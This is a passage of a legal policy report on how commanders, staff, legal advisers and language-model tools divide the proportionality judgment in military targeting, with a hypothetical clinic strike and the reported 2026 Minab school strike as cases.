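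Freedom to refuse comes from the duties to refrain from a disproportionate attack and to cancel or suspend one that turns out to be unlawful. People can carry out these duties only if they have the authority to say no and enough time to use it. An officer who may only acknowledge someone else's decision does not meet this condition, and neither does a commander who has the formal power to stop the clinic strike but learns about the school bus after the missile has hit.

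The law doesn't clearly require commanders to have reasons of their own. Neither article requires anyone to explain or record a proportionality decision, and an experienced officer may judge well without being able to put much of the judgment into words. This report includes the condition because the other three are hard to observe from outside. A commander who can say why the rockets mattered enough, and what different facts would have led to a refusal, has probably weighed the case, but one who can only repeat the sentence in the draft opinion may or may not have. The Mostar judgment shows why stated reasons matter. The judges gave strong facts on both sides and then a conclusion, and readers have had to guess how they got from one to the other.

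The proportionality rule applies to the harm and advantage expected before an attack, not to its outcome. How the attacker weighed them therefore matters even if the right people survive and the right target is destroyed. The ICTY's digest, *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), stresses that the rule uses the words "expected" and "anticipated" and does not refer to the actual damage or the advantage achieved. It also cites Germany's statement, on ratifying the Protocol, that a decision must be judged on the information available at the time and not with hindsight. The judges found that the shelling of a football match in a Sarajevo suburb had clearly been expected, when planned, to cause excessive civilian harm, even though half of the victims turned out to be soldiers. JINSA makes the same point in defence of attackers, arguing that an attack should be judged by whether the person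 launching it made a reasonable assessment at that moment.

Someone could accept this and still make a better version of the objection. A court will ask whether a reasonable commander *could* have approved the strike, and if so, it may seem irrelevant that the real commander signed without reading or copied the answer from a machine. Nasu (2025) distinguishes outside reviewers, who apply targeting law to evaluate an operation afterwards, from armed forces, who apply it during the operation, through training, supervision and responsible command, to carry out their obligations. A reviewer can start from a decision that somebody has already made, but at 13:00 the commander still has to make it. Somebody must consider the rockets, the patients and the deadline to know whether a reasonable commander could approve the strike on the shed, so the objection does not make that work optional.

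The duties in Article 57 also concern conduct, not just the quality of the answer. People must "do everything feasible to verify" a target before an attack, and they can fail to do so even if the target later proves to be what they had assumed.

The objection is partly right, because a commander who approves the clinic strike without reading the file has probably not breached Article 51(5)(b) if he or she happens to reach an answer that a reasonable commander could have reached. The stronger complaint would be that the commander did not do everything feasible to verify the target, as Article 57 requires, but even that would depend on how much of the checking other staff had properly done.

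## Who does the weighing: the commander, the staff and the legal adviser

In a strike on the rocket shed beside the clinic, the staff would prepare the decision, the legal adviser would advise and the commander would decide. The law treats these three jobs differently, and a language model could take over much of one while leaving another untouched. People who discuss AI in targeting often fail to distinguish these jobs when they ask whether there is "a human in the loop".

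### Planning, deciding and advising in the treaty

The duties in Article 57 fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", so they bind planners as well as commanders. The proportionality clause requires them to "refrain from deciding to launch" an attack that would cause excessive harm. A planner can decline to propose a disproportionate strike, but only someone with the power to launch it can refrain from deciding to launch it. The text therefore seems to leave the final weighing of harm against military advantage to whoever approves the strike.

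States have disagreed about how far down the ranks these duties go. Switzerland at first accepted the duties to take precautions only for officers commanding a battalion or larger unit, but later withdrew that reservation. The United Kingdom declared that the duty to cancel or suspend an attack binds only people with the authority and practical possibility to do so. Both statements concern people in command. A legal adviser is not obviously among "those who plan or decide", but an adviser who proposes a different bomb or a later hour is helping to plan the attack in the ordinary sense.

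Article 82 of Additional Protocol I obliges states to have legal advisers on hand when they are needed, so that commanders "at the appropriate level" can get advice on applying the Geneva Conventions and the Protocol. Dinstein (2021), in *Legal Advisers in the Field during Armed Conflict*, notes that the provision was quite innovative in 1977 and that the United States does not object to it, though it objects to many other parts of the Protocol. The Red Cross considers the provision customary law, binding on states in every kind of armed conflict.

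Article 82 leaves states wide discretion in how they use legal advisers. According to the ICRC's *Legal Advisers in Armed Forces*, some may appoint advisers at nearly every level of command, others only at higher headquarters and military academies, and others only as the need arises. The article does not require a commander to consult a lawyer before each strike, to wait for a written opinion or to follow it. A lawyer's approval is neither necessary nor sufficient for a strike to be lawful.

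A language model probably could not be the adviser that Article 82 requires, because the ICRC describes advisers as people whom states recruit, train and place in the military hierarchy. A government that gave its commanders a chatbot and no lawyers would struggle to show that it had complied, but the article does not prevent a human adviser from using a language model.

### Why American legal review is advice

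The usual American formula is "JAGs advise; commanders decide", where a JAG is a judge advocate. Baker, Altenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of the Judge Advocates General and of Judge Advocates*, base this division on the commander's accountability for everything the unit does or fails to do, whatever the lawyers advised. Federal law also forbids anyone in the Defense Department to interfere with a judge advocate's independent legal advice. The adviser is therefore free to object, but the commander has the formal power to go ahead anyway.

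A former American commander told *The Economist* that "the ultimate lawyer is the commander", according to the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya. In this account, a lawyer reviewing targets tells the commander what the consequences of a strike would be but does not forbid it.

Israel is the exception, according to Dinstein, because military lawyers there can in practice veto a commander's decision. An Israeli commission that investigated the 2006 war with Hezbollah thought that commanders in battle should concentrate on fighting instead of consulting lawyers. Dinstein replies that the advisers sit in large headquarters, where staff discussions happen all the time, and that excluding only the lawyer from them would be illogical. A lawyer with a veto who signs a model's draft without thinking may settle the matter, whereas in the American system the commander still has to decide, at least formally.

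In the full American formula, Baker and colleagues write, commanders decide "as between lawfully available options", so somebody must first work out which options are lawful, and that is usually the adviser. This causes little trouble when the question is whether a treaty bans a particular weapon. But an adviser who lists the 14:00 strike on the shed as a lawful option has already judged that six deaths would not be excessive. A commander who accepts the list without asking about that judgment is choosing only between tactics.

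General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, has drawn a similar line. Just Security's *Can We Do This?* reports that he told National Defense University graduates that military leaders may address "can we do this?" but not "should we do this?". He was concerned with deference to civilian authority. The two questions are hard to separate in a proportionality opinion, because whether the commander can legally attack the shed depends on whether six deaths are too many.

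### What advisers say they do

Tony Montgomery was a senior lawyer at US European Command during NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, and the legal member of the group that reviewed all fixed targets. Planning had begun in the summer of 1998, so he saw sets of targets develop over months. He explains in *Legal Perspective from the EUCOM Targeting Cell* that advisers help to ensure that a decision rests on known facts or reasonable assumptions. The assumptions usually become clear only after someone has sifted through the facts. They include assumptions about the weather, how well a weapon will work, whether people will be present and how the strike will affect the enemy. The adviser speaks up when an assumption goes further than a reasonable person would accept.

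Montgomery calls the final decision a subjective one about the value of innocent lives and of the military objective. Advisers may offer an opinion on it, "just like anyone involved", but they do not "approve or disapprove targets". On this account, much of an adviser's usefulness comes from reading the file before the weighing begins. The clinic file includes two assumptions, that the building will be nearly empty at 03:00 and that the enemy will keep to the twelve-hour timetable. A lawyer who starts from a finished paragraph that states both as facts is less likely to notice that they are assumptions.

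Craig Jones, a geographer at Newcastle University, interviewed more than 60 legal advisers, commanders and others with targeting experience, mostly American and Israeli, for his book *The War Lawyers*. His summary for the Lieber Institute, *Legal Advice in Modern Aerial Warfare*, attributes more influence to advisers than Montgomery does. Advisers repeatedly told him that commanders asked "can we go ahead?", as if seeking permission. One thought his advice had an "almost divine power" to make commanders hesitate. A senior Air Force lawyer felt more like a chaplain, because commanders wanted moral absolution as well as legal advice. In Jones (2021), *Almost divine power*, another adviser describes himself as "the sole remaining impediment to a sentence of death".

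In one account from a special operations task force in Baghdad during the war against Islamic State, judge advocates, air controllers and others had to approve each strike. Each held a table tennis paddle that was green on one side and red on the other, and the commander authorised the strike once all the paddles showed green. An official who worked there said this sometimes took seconds. Doctrine makes the lawyer an adviser, but this procedure treated the lawyer's advice as one of several required approvals.

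The same interviews include lawyers whom commanders sidelined or ignored. During the 1991 Gulf War, an Air Force planner had a legal adviser removed from the targeting cell after a personality clash. In Afghanistan, an adviser says he made it "crystal clear" that a strike on a convoy should not go ahead, because nobody had positively identified the target and children were present. The commander disregarded him, and the vehicles turned out to be carrying civilians.

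The people Jones interviewed may have exaggerated their own importance, and the interviews took place before armed forces had language models. But they also complained of being ignored, which makes boasting a less likely explanation for the rest of what they said. Those complaints also show how much depends on the personalities of the people involved.

Time also limits what legal advisers can tell a commander. According to Jones, about 85 per cent of targets in the campaign against Islamic State from 2014 were dynamic. Advisers told him they were "fact happy" with planned targets, meaning confident in the intelligence, but many acknowledged serious gaps when targets appeared suddenly. In those cases they learned to give their bottom line first, so a commander with time for only one sentence hears the lawyer's conclusion but very little of the basis for it.

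### How far the opinion settles the matter

There are no public figures on how often commanders depart from legal advice, or how often a lawyer's description of a case effectively decides it before the commander reviews it. Such figures would be hard to interpret, because if a commander always agreed with the adviser, the commander might be deferring, the adviser might have learned what the commander would accept, or most of the cases might have been easy.

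The available testimony suggests that commanders rely heavily on their legal advisers. Baker and colleagues quote Phil Breedlove, a retired general who was NATO's top commander in Europe. He said that a commander in combat turns to the JAG, whose opinion either enables the commander or suggests caution, and then "makes a decision based on what the JAG tells them". Breedlove was praising the arrangement, so he seems to regard such reliance as normal.

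An adviser can steer the commander's decision without writing anything false. Suppose there are two accurate opinions on the clinic. The first begins with forty rockets that the enemy will move within hours, gives the estimate of six deaths and concludes that the strike is lawful. The second begins with six patients in a working clinic, adds that the timetable comes from one source, and mentions that a drone might be able to follow the trucks. A busy commander would probably approve the strike after reading the first, but ask some questions after reading the second.

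A legal opinion approving a strike probably goes unchallenged more often than one opposing it. A commander who wants to strike has a reason to question a lawyer who objects, as the Afghan case suggests, but much less reason to question one who agrees. No public study of commanders has tested this, but if it is true, a wrong "yes" in a language model's draft would get less scrutiny than a wrong "no".

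Legal advisers can give the commander more to decide by offering alternatives. The Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Swiss Army* quotes official Swiss commentary under which a legal officer can, if necessary, identify concrete and legally sound alternatives. If the adviser's opinion on the clinic sets out the smaller warhead and the pursuit of the trucks alongside the 14:00 strike that the staff proposed, the commander has to compare the options instead of just approving the strike.

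### The argument that the weighing moves

These accounts support an argument that assistance from a language model shifts part of the legal judgment, even if a lawyer signs the opinion and a commander approves the strike:

1. Commanders rely on the legal opinion when they judge proportionality.
2. The opinion's conclusion depends on its framing, meaning which facts come first, how it describes the advantage and which alternatives it mentions.
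3. When a model summarises the file or drafts the opinion, the model supplies the framing.
4. Therefore part of the weighing moves to the model.

Commanders rely on legal opinions to varying degrees. In the clinic example, the commander probably knows the campaign better than the lawyer does and has a view of how much destroying the rockets would matter, but may know nothing about the clinic beyond what the staff have written. Commanders are therefore likely to rely on the legal opinion more for civilian harm than for military advantage. They rely on it less when they have already decided to strike and treat the lawyer as an obstacle.

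Framing matters most in close cases. No honest wording would justify a strike on the camp where people knit socks. But if the rockets are bound for the reserve depot, the order of the facts might lead a reasonable commander to approve the strike or reject it. So the second premise, though weak in easy cases, is strong in the cases where armed forces most need a judgment.

How much of the framing the model supplies depends largely on when the lawyer turns to it. If the lawyer reads the file, settles on a view and dictates the reasons for the model to write up, the framing is mostly the lawyer's. The staff in the Modern War Institute's account used a model this way for their operations order. If the lawyer asks for a draft before reading the file, or never reads it, the model supplies most of the framing, within whatever template someone has written for it.

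The inference is weaker than it looks, because influencing a judgment is different from making it. A weather forecaster may determine whether an attack goes ahead, but nobody would think the forecaster had weighed civilian lives. If the premises hold, the argument shows that a model's choice of words can change the answer. It shows that people have stopped weighing only if neither the adviser nor the commander compared the harm with the advantage for themselves.

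If nobody who planned or decided on the strike weighed the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, it may be misleading to say that the weighing has moved to the model. Whether the model weighed anything is disputed, and it may have produced a fluent paragraph without any comparison taking place. The legal objection is the same either way, because Article 57 puts the duty on those who plan or decide, and none of them performed it.

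### Preparation by people and preparation by a model

An experienced officer might reply that staffs have always prepared the commander's decision. A captain drafts the legal opinion, perhaps reusing paragraphs from last month's, a colonel corrects and signs it, and a general approves the strike after a short briefing, without reading the whole file. If the general still has a judgment to make under this arrangement, it is hard to see why that would change when software writes the first draft.

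Preparation by a model is not objectionable in itself, since a captain who prepares a draft also influences the general through its framing, and may be tired, biased or eager to please. The most important difference is that the captain has presumably read the file and thought about it. When a model prepares the draft, the lawyer who signs it may be the first person in a position to weigh the case, while believing that the work is already done.

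The captain can also answer for the draft. A colonel who doubts the sentence about the empty clinic can ask where it came from and learn that an intelligence officer said so by phone. A model will also give an explanation if asked, but the explanation is newly generated text that may not match what produced the original sentence. Because the model has no commission, professional licence or reputation to lose, as the captain does, the signing lawyer must answer for framing that no colleague chose.

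Trust in a model also develops differently from trust in a lawyer. Breedlove said that whenever he took a new command, he needed a relationship with a JAG that began with complete trust. Over months, a commander learns that one lawyer is cautious about hospitals and another is quick but careless with dates. In 2026, other models replaced Claude in Maven within a few months, which left users little time to learn the habits of any of them. If ten headquarters use the same model, it could also leave the same kind of fact out of every draft, whereas ten captains tend to make different mistakes.

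A model has some advantages over a military lawyer. Testers could run it on a thousand old files and count the omissions, which would be impractical with a person, and concern about promotion can't influence its advice. But somebody chooses its instructions, and the legal protection for independent advice was written for lawyers. If a department's standard template instructed a model to presume that fewer than ten expected deaths were acceptable, it is unclear whether that would count as interfering with the adviser who received the draft.

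### Pressure on judge advocates since 2025

A legal adviser can guard against a bad draft only if he or she has time to disagree with it and feels free to do so. In early 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, fired the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying they had been potential "roadblocks" to the president's orders. The Navy's top lawyer had retired early, according to *Safeguarding the Role of America's Military Lawyers* (West, 2026), though news reports often list that officer among those fired.

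West, writing for the advocacy group Protect Democracy, argues that the dismissals were a warning to every judge advocate that unwelcome advice can damage a career. West expects some to withhold their objections as a result. The dismissed officers advised the leaders of their services on administrative matters and ran the organisations in which operational lawyers make their careers. They did not review strikes, so any effect on targeting would be indirect. West's argument about incentives is plausible, but there is no public example of an adviser softening a strike opinion because of the firings. Congress has since required the defence secretary to notify it, with a reason, within five days of removing an officer from one of these posts.

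Legal advisers can leave for reasons other than pressure. Brigadier General Eric Widmar, the legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, announced in July 2026 that he would retire almost a year early. He told Rutledge that he wanted to live with his wife again after two years apart (*Senior Military Adviser to Joint Chiefs Is Retiring Earlier Than Expected*, 2026).

Hegseth sees the problem differently. In March 2026 he ordered a "ruthless, no-excuses review" of the military's legal offices, which he called bloated and duplicative. Olay (2026) reported in *Hegseth calls for assessment, alignment of DOW legal functions, operations* that he complained the offices had pulled judge advocates away from advising commanders in places "where seconds and minutes count". His order, the Department of War's *Directed Assessment and Alignment of Legal Functions* (2026), recommends leaving operational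 law and the law of armed conflict with judge advocates and moving contracts, property and most litigation to civilian lawyers. It requires every recommendation to preserve the judge advocates' statutory independence. It also allows the services to propose their top lawyers for three-star rank, which partly addresses West's objection that the new appointees have only two stars and may miss the most important meetings.

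If the services carried out that order as written, strike reviews might get more lawyers. The results were due within 45 days, but Just Security's *Armed forces need military justice review panel* reports that none were published by the deadline. In May, Hegseth set up a standing panel under the Pentagon's general counsel to examine the whole military legal system. He had disbanded an independent panel of 13 experts the year before, according to Military Times' *Hegseth orders broad review of military legal system* (2026). A Pentagon headline of 4 November, listed in Semblen's *Pentagon Official Discusses Forthcoming Review of Military Legal System* (2026), still called a review forthcoming.

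Hegseth wrote in his May memo that the new review was "not about diminishing the essential role" of legal experts. Steve Lepper, a retired Air Force lawyer, told Defense One that the review looked like an attempt to take oversight away from Congress (*Hegseth memo calls for sweeping, open-ended review of Pentagon's legal system*, 2026). Lepper had also heard from serving lawyers that government lawyers outside the military were writing most of the opinions on matters such as the Iran conflict and handing them to judge advocates to implement. His account is second-hand and seems to concern the legal basis for whole operations more than individual targets. If it is true, some judge advocates already receive finished conclusions from above, and being handed a model's draft would be familiar to them.

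Both sides agree that too many military lawyers are doing civilian work, though Hegseth authorised much of it. In August 2025 he approved the use of up to 600 judge advocates, about an eighth of those on active duty, as temporary immigration judges. Dozens more have worked as federal prosecutors. In June 2026 Republican lawmakers removed a proposed limit on such postings (Novelly 2026, *GOP lawmakers axe provision to limit the use of JAGs*). A bipartisan proposal would have auditors examine how the postings affect readiness and morale (Novelly 2026, *Congress wants answers on Pentagon’s use of military lawyers in civilian jobs*). A shortage of lawyers would make a tool that drafts legal opinions more attractive and leave the remaining lawyers less time to check its drafts.

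Ideas about what the law requires are changing too. In *Violent, Vicious, and Fast*, Modirzadeh studies a group of American military lawyers who are preparing for large-scale combat operations, the armed forces' term for war against an equal such as China. She draws on doctrine, planning documents and conversations with serving and former advisers. The lawyers think that two decades of counterterrorism taught commanders and the public to mistake cautious policy for law, and that the resulting expectations would be unworkable in a war for survival. They present their work as a modest clarification, but Modirzadeh thinks it is a far-reaching attempt to change how the law is interpreted, with more discretion for commanders, less outside scrutiny and much greater civilian death and destruction.

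She also considers the replies that this is merely prudent planning and that it is better than involving no lawyers. Her evidence concerns how lawyers prepare for a future war, so it can't establish how they advise on strikes now. It does show that people disagreed about how to frame a legal opinion before any model drafted one. Whoever writes a model's template or selects its reference documents will have to take a side, perhaps without noticing, and that choice could affect every draft.

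Some officers expect to fight with no lawyer on call. In *Empowering Army Leaders*, published in the Army's field artillery bulletin, Smith, a judge advocate, proposes shortening the path from the sensor that finds a target to the weapon that attacks it by removing the legal adviser at the command post. His main reason is that each radio transmission can reveal a headquarters to the enemy. He adds that brigade lawyers are rarely in the forward command posts that control much of the fighting. He would train officers at all levels to apply the law themselves, but he insists that he does not want to abolish the lawyers' role.

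Smith does not propose a language model as a substitute for the lawyer, but a commander who lost radio contact with the lawyer would have an obvious reason to consult a model that ran on a computer inside the command post. The commander would then read the model's framing directly, with no adviser to go back to the file and find the assumptions behind it.

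## When the model summarises the file

A language model's summary leaves out most of the file, and a legal adviser who has read only the summary can't tell whether the missing parts mattered. This risk is easy to miss because the model offers no opinion on the strike and the adviser still decides what the facts mean in law.

### What goes missing from forty pages

Suppose the target file on the rocket shed is forty pages long and its evidence about the clinic next door is less certain. The satellite images of the clinic are fourteen months old and show closed shutters and an empty car park. Five later entries, all based on those images, describe the clinic as disused. Page 31 contains a single report, eleven days old, from a local source who says the clinic has reopened. The specialists who assessed civilian harm worked from the images, so they estimated zero deaths.

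The lawyer asks a model for a two-page summary, which at about 400 words a page means reducing 16,000 words to 800. A general summary usually follows the main story, which in this file is that the enemy has put rockets beside an empty building. The model might therefore leave out the one entry that contradicts all the others, as a person might, but that entry may be the most valuable one in the file to a legal adviser.

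Shortening also changes the sentences that remain. Phrases such as "possibly", "on two occasions" and "as of last January" are easy to cut, because the sentence is still grammatical without them and reads better.

| In the file | In the summary | What the lawyer has no reason to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Images taken 14 months ago show no sign that the clinic is in use | The clinic is disused | Has anyone looked since? |
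| Five entries describe the clinic as closed, all citing the same images | Multiple reports confirm that the clinic is closed | Did anyone observe this separately? |
| A local source reported 11 days ago that the clinic had reopened | Nothing | Is the source right? |
| The harm estimate assumes that the clinic is empty | Expected civilian deaths: none | What would the estimate be if the clinic were open? |

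A lawyer who suspects that a model has invented a fact can look for it in the file, and page references make this quick. Omissions are harder to catch, because a summary has no page reference for a report it leaves out. The only sure way to find page 31 is to read the file, which takes about an hour and uses up the time the summary was supposed to save. Instructing the model to stop at any contradiction would help, but if no warning appears, the lawyer still doesn't know whether the file was consistent or the model missed a contradiction.

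### One line and two legal duties

If page 31 is right, the strike at 14:00 would probably kill six civilians instead of none. When a staff expects no civilian deaths, almost any military advantage will justify an attack. With six expected deaths, and rockets on their way to a reserve depot, reasonable commanders could disagree about whether to strike. Because one line was lost, a case of the hardest kind seems to need no judgment. The loss may also change who decides, since a strike expected to kill six civilians could exceed the local commander's authority.

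The line matters before anyone compares harm with advantage, because it bears on the duty to verify the target. The target is the shed rather than the clinic, but clinic staff who have come back to work may be keeping supplies there again, so the report casts some doubt on the target too. The Red Cross's study of customary law sets out a parallel duty to do everything feasible to assess whether the expected harm would be excessive. A drone could fly past in twenty minutes and count the people at the clinic door. After reading page 31, a military staff would struggle to explain why it had not sent one, but the summary alone would give it no reason to do so.

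The summary is not necessarily a defence for the commander, because page 31 was in the file and so counts as available information under the Galić test. The commander could reply that relying on the staff is reasonable, and a court would probably accept this if a competent officer had condensed the file. It is less clear that a court would accept it for a summary nobody had checked against the file. The answer might depend on how often such summaries go wrong and whether the commander had reason to know.

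### How often models overstate what they read

The best-known measurement of overgeneralisation in model summaries comes from science rather than war. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, looking for conclusions broader than the originals supported, such as a result about the patients in one trial restated as a claim about patients in general. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26 to 73 per cent of cases. Most of the models made broader claims than the original even when explicitly asked for accuracy, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones. In a direct comparison, the models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to contain broad generalisations.

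The same kind of error turns "the clinic looked closed fourteen months ago" into "the clinic is closed". But the percentages don't carry over to target files, which are less orderly than scientific papers and mix images, tables and short messages of uneven reliability. The test measured lost qualifications more than lost reports, so it is weaker evidence about page 31. It also covered models from 2025 and earlier, and the newer ones now in Maven may do better or worse. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest lowering the "temperature", a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words, and testing models for this error. A military lawyer would want that testing done on old target files, with the model the lawyer uses.

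Overstatement can sometimes count against a strike. A model that turned "one source reports that the clinic has reopened" into "the clinic has reopened" would make the strike look worse than the evidence warranted. However, staffs compile target files to support a proposed attack, so most of the cautious sentences in them probably support the claims that a place is military and that few civilians are nearby. If a model removed the caution from every sentence equally, the summary would usually be more favourable to the strike than the file was.

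Even a small error rate would matter at the pace of the Iran campaign. If one summary in a hundred left out a decisive line, a thousand targets would mean about ten such omissions.

### Information and legal reasoning

Taylor Woodcock, a scholar of international law, argues in the 2024 article *Human/Machine(-Learning) Interactions, Human Agency and the International Humanitarian Law Proportionality Standard* that software can shape legal reasoning even when it only supplies intelligence. Woodcock is disputing a common defence of decision-support systems by armed forces, that the software only provides information and people make the judgment. Woodcock also objects to software that recommends an answer on proportionality.

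This is persuasive because lawyers use the law to decide which facts to look for, and each new fact can raise another legal question. A lawyer who reads that the clinic may have reopened will consider warnings, smaller warheads and the time of day, while one who reads that it is disused has no reason to. Both could apply the proportionality rule correctly to the facts they have, but only the first knows enough to exercise genuine judgment.

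One could reply that this is true of every briefing. Voss (2025), in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, makes much the same point about intelligence analysis in general, which underlies decisions on whether a target is military, whether an attack is proportionate and which precautions would work. Human analysts have their own biases, and databases lose facts even when no language model is involved. Woodcock's argument is therefore a reason to ask how often each method loses a material fact and whether anyone would notice, rather than a reason to prefer every older method to every new one. The American military's older methods appear to have lost such a fact about a school in southern Iran.

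### The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the town of Minab. In *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis for Just Security, Orenstein (2026) counts three missiles in rapid succession and says between 170 and 264 pupils were present, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. The monitoring group Airwars (2026) counts at least two missiles and reports that they also hit an adjacent pharmacy.

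Estimates of the death toll range from 156 to 182. Airwars, in an assessment updated in October, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran counts 157 dead according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and at least 156 according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). In March the mission's chair had spoken of more than 168 dead, according to UN News (2026). Iran's ambassador to the UN gave a higher total of at least 175, as The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026) reports. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults, according to Cohen's CNN report *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The later counts by Airwars and the UN mission are probably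 the most reliable, because both had months to check and neither works for a party to the war.

The school shared a block with buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and its site had once been part of their base. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence went up between the school and the base sometime from 2013 to 2016. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), carrying *Washington Post* reporting, dates the wall to 2015 and adds that the school had its own entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area visible on Google Earth. The school may still have had a connection to the Guards' navy. That alone would not have made it a lawful target, since a school does not become a military objective because of who runs it.

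The United States has come close to accepting responsibility but has not formally done so. Admiral Cooper told a House committee in May that only one of a few dozen allegations of civilian casualties, the one in Minab, "correlated with a U.S. strike" (Bowman, 2026, *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program*). In June President Trump said that nobody had done it on purpose and that "mistakes are made".

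### A note in the wrong system

The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so nearly everything known about the cause comes from unnamed officials. The most detailed account of the data is a *Los Angeles Times* report, retold in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed that the supposed naval facility had changed and recorded this in a digital tool that was not connected to the official database that staffs use to develop targets. Others reviewed the site several times in later years, but nobody updated the database. Its core dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years behind schedule.

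In July, 25 Democratic senators repeated the main points in a U.S. Senate letter (2026) to Hegseth and Cooper, but cautioned that the reports might not be accurate. They asked for the complete inquiry within a week. Senator Tim Kaine (2026) separately asked which formal procedure applies once an analyst raises a concern about a target, a question that matters as much as the missing connection between the databases.

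CNN's sources describe a different failure. They told Cohen that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that the intelligence on possible Iranian targets was severely out of date, for "expediency", as they rushed to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that these warnings appeared inside the Pentagon's own target-development platform.

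Both accounts could be true, but they call for different remedies. The analyst's note never reached the people choosing targets, so connecting the systems might have saved the school. A language model with access to the separate tool might have included the note in a summary. The warnings about the age of the data did reach senior commanders, who apparently decided not to act on them, so a summary would not have helped.

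It may take a long time to settle which failure mattered more. The general who led the inquiry submitted a first version in April, and Central Command has held it since. By early July the command had not ordered the full intelligence review that usually follows a notable strike. A US official told Cohen that the inquiry was meant to replace that review, but another source said both could have been done at the same time.

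### What AI contributed

In September 2026 Bloomberg published a longer account of the inquiry, citing officials involved. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises that account in a partisan newsletter, and its headline goes further than the findings. The investigators blamed outdated intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Staff had used Maven to build and check lists of proposed targets in minutes, which used to take hours. Some people at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it didn't do so for Minab.

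Palantir told Bloomberg that it was "not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag errors that people have missed. This doesn't prove that the old version was defective, because companies often improve a product after an accident it did not cause. But if the report about staff expectations is right, some users thought the software was already checking the intelligence for errors, which Palantir says was not its responsibility.

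Other accounts of the inquiry put less weight on AI. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* cites internal findings, reported by the *New York Times*, that the misidentification was a "common – but sometimes devastating – human error in wartime" and was not caused by technology. The post doubts that anyone can separate human error from the systems through which people receive their intelligence. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence but fed it into decisions at unprecedented speed, with fewer opportunities to verify it.

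The argument about speed is plausible, given how many targets American forces hit on the first day. But applying it to Minab would require knowing how long anyone spent on this target and whether they would have spent longer without Maven. The senators point out in their letter that the administration had weeks to plan the war, so any shortage of time may have been partly a choice.

It is also unclear whether AI selected the school. EconoTimes, citing Bloomberg, reports that Maven recommended the site as a target. But the building had been in the target database for years before language models became part of Maven, so the software did not have to find it. Maven may have retrieved the old entry, ranked it or matched it with a weapon. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but his statement doesn't show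 what that person had read.

None of these accounts describes a language model summarising the file on the school. Peak daily use of generative AI in Maven rose 4,425 per cent during the campaign, by one measure the Pentagon gave to Breaking Defense, but that figure covers the whole system. The role of AI in the strike remains unresolved, including whether any language model was involved.

### Whether the strike was unlawful

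On 17 September, the UN mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike and that the strike amounted to the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). The mission also concluded that the United States had failed to do "everything feasible to verify that [the target] was a military objective". It had asked American officials for information and meetings but received no response. The mission made its findings without seeing the target file, and "reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower threshold than the proof a criminal court needs.

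Two earlier analyses also concentrate on verification. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the reported use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. Orenstein, quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab Revisited* (2026), argues that approving a strike on a fixed site without maintaining current, verified intelligence is a separate violation of Article 57 if the attacker is able to observe the site. On this view, the breach began before anyone launched a missile, when staff let the entry become outdated and then relied on it.

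American officials and their supporters have called the strike a mistake. Lawfare notes that the word has rhetorical value and raises the question of its legal effect, since a deliberate attack on a protected building differs from one made in error. A state's duty to verify requires only feasible checks, so a state that makes them properly and is still wrong has not breached it. That defence is weak for a building whose wall and playground had been visible in satellite images for years. To convict an individual, a court would generally have to find that this person had a guilty state of mind, and there may be no such person when the failure is spread over seven years and several offices. On the public evidence, the case that the United States breached its duty to verify is considerably stronger than the case against any individual.

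Legal scholars are still working on the question. *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) presents the first part of a new analysis of the evidence, published in November.

Proportionality plays little part in this debate, although the strike killed more than 150 people. If the building was a school with no military use, there was no lawful target and so no military advantage to weigh against the deaths. If the staff believed it was a naval facility, they presumably expected few civilians there, so the strike would easily have passed the proportionality test. As with the clinic, an error about the building made it seem unnecessary to weigh civilian harm.

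### What a lawyer with only the file could have caught

It is unclear from the published accounts whether a legal adviser reviewed this target and, if so, what the file contained. The accounts do describe where the evidence about the school was.

| Evidence about the building | Where it was | Could a lawyer have found it in the file? |
|---|---|---|
| Its classification as a naval facility | The official target database | Yes, and it would have been reassuring |
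| The age of the intelligence | Dates on the images, and alerts in the targeting platform | Probably, if lawyers could see the dates or the alerts |
| The analyst's note from 2019 | A separate intelligence tool | No |
| The wall, the entrances and the play area | Newer satellite images, some of them public | No, but a short search outside the file could have shown them |
| Children arriving for lessons | Only at the site itself | No, somebody would have had to watch the school |

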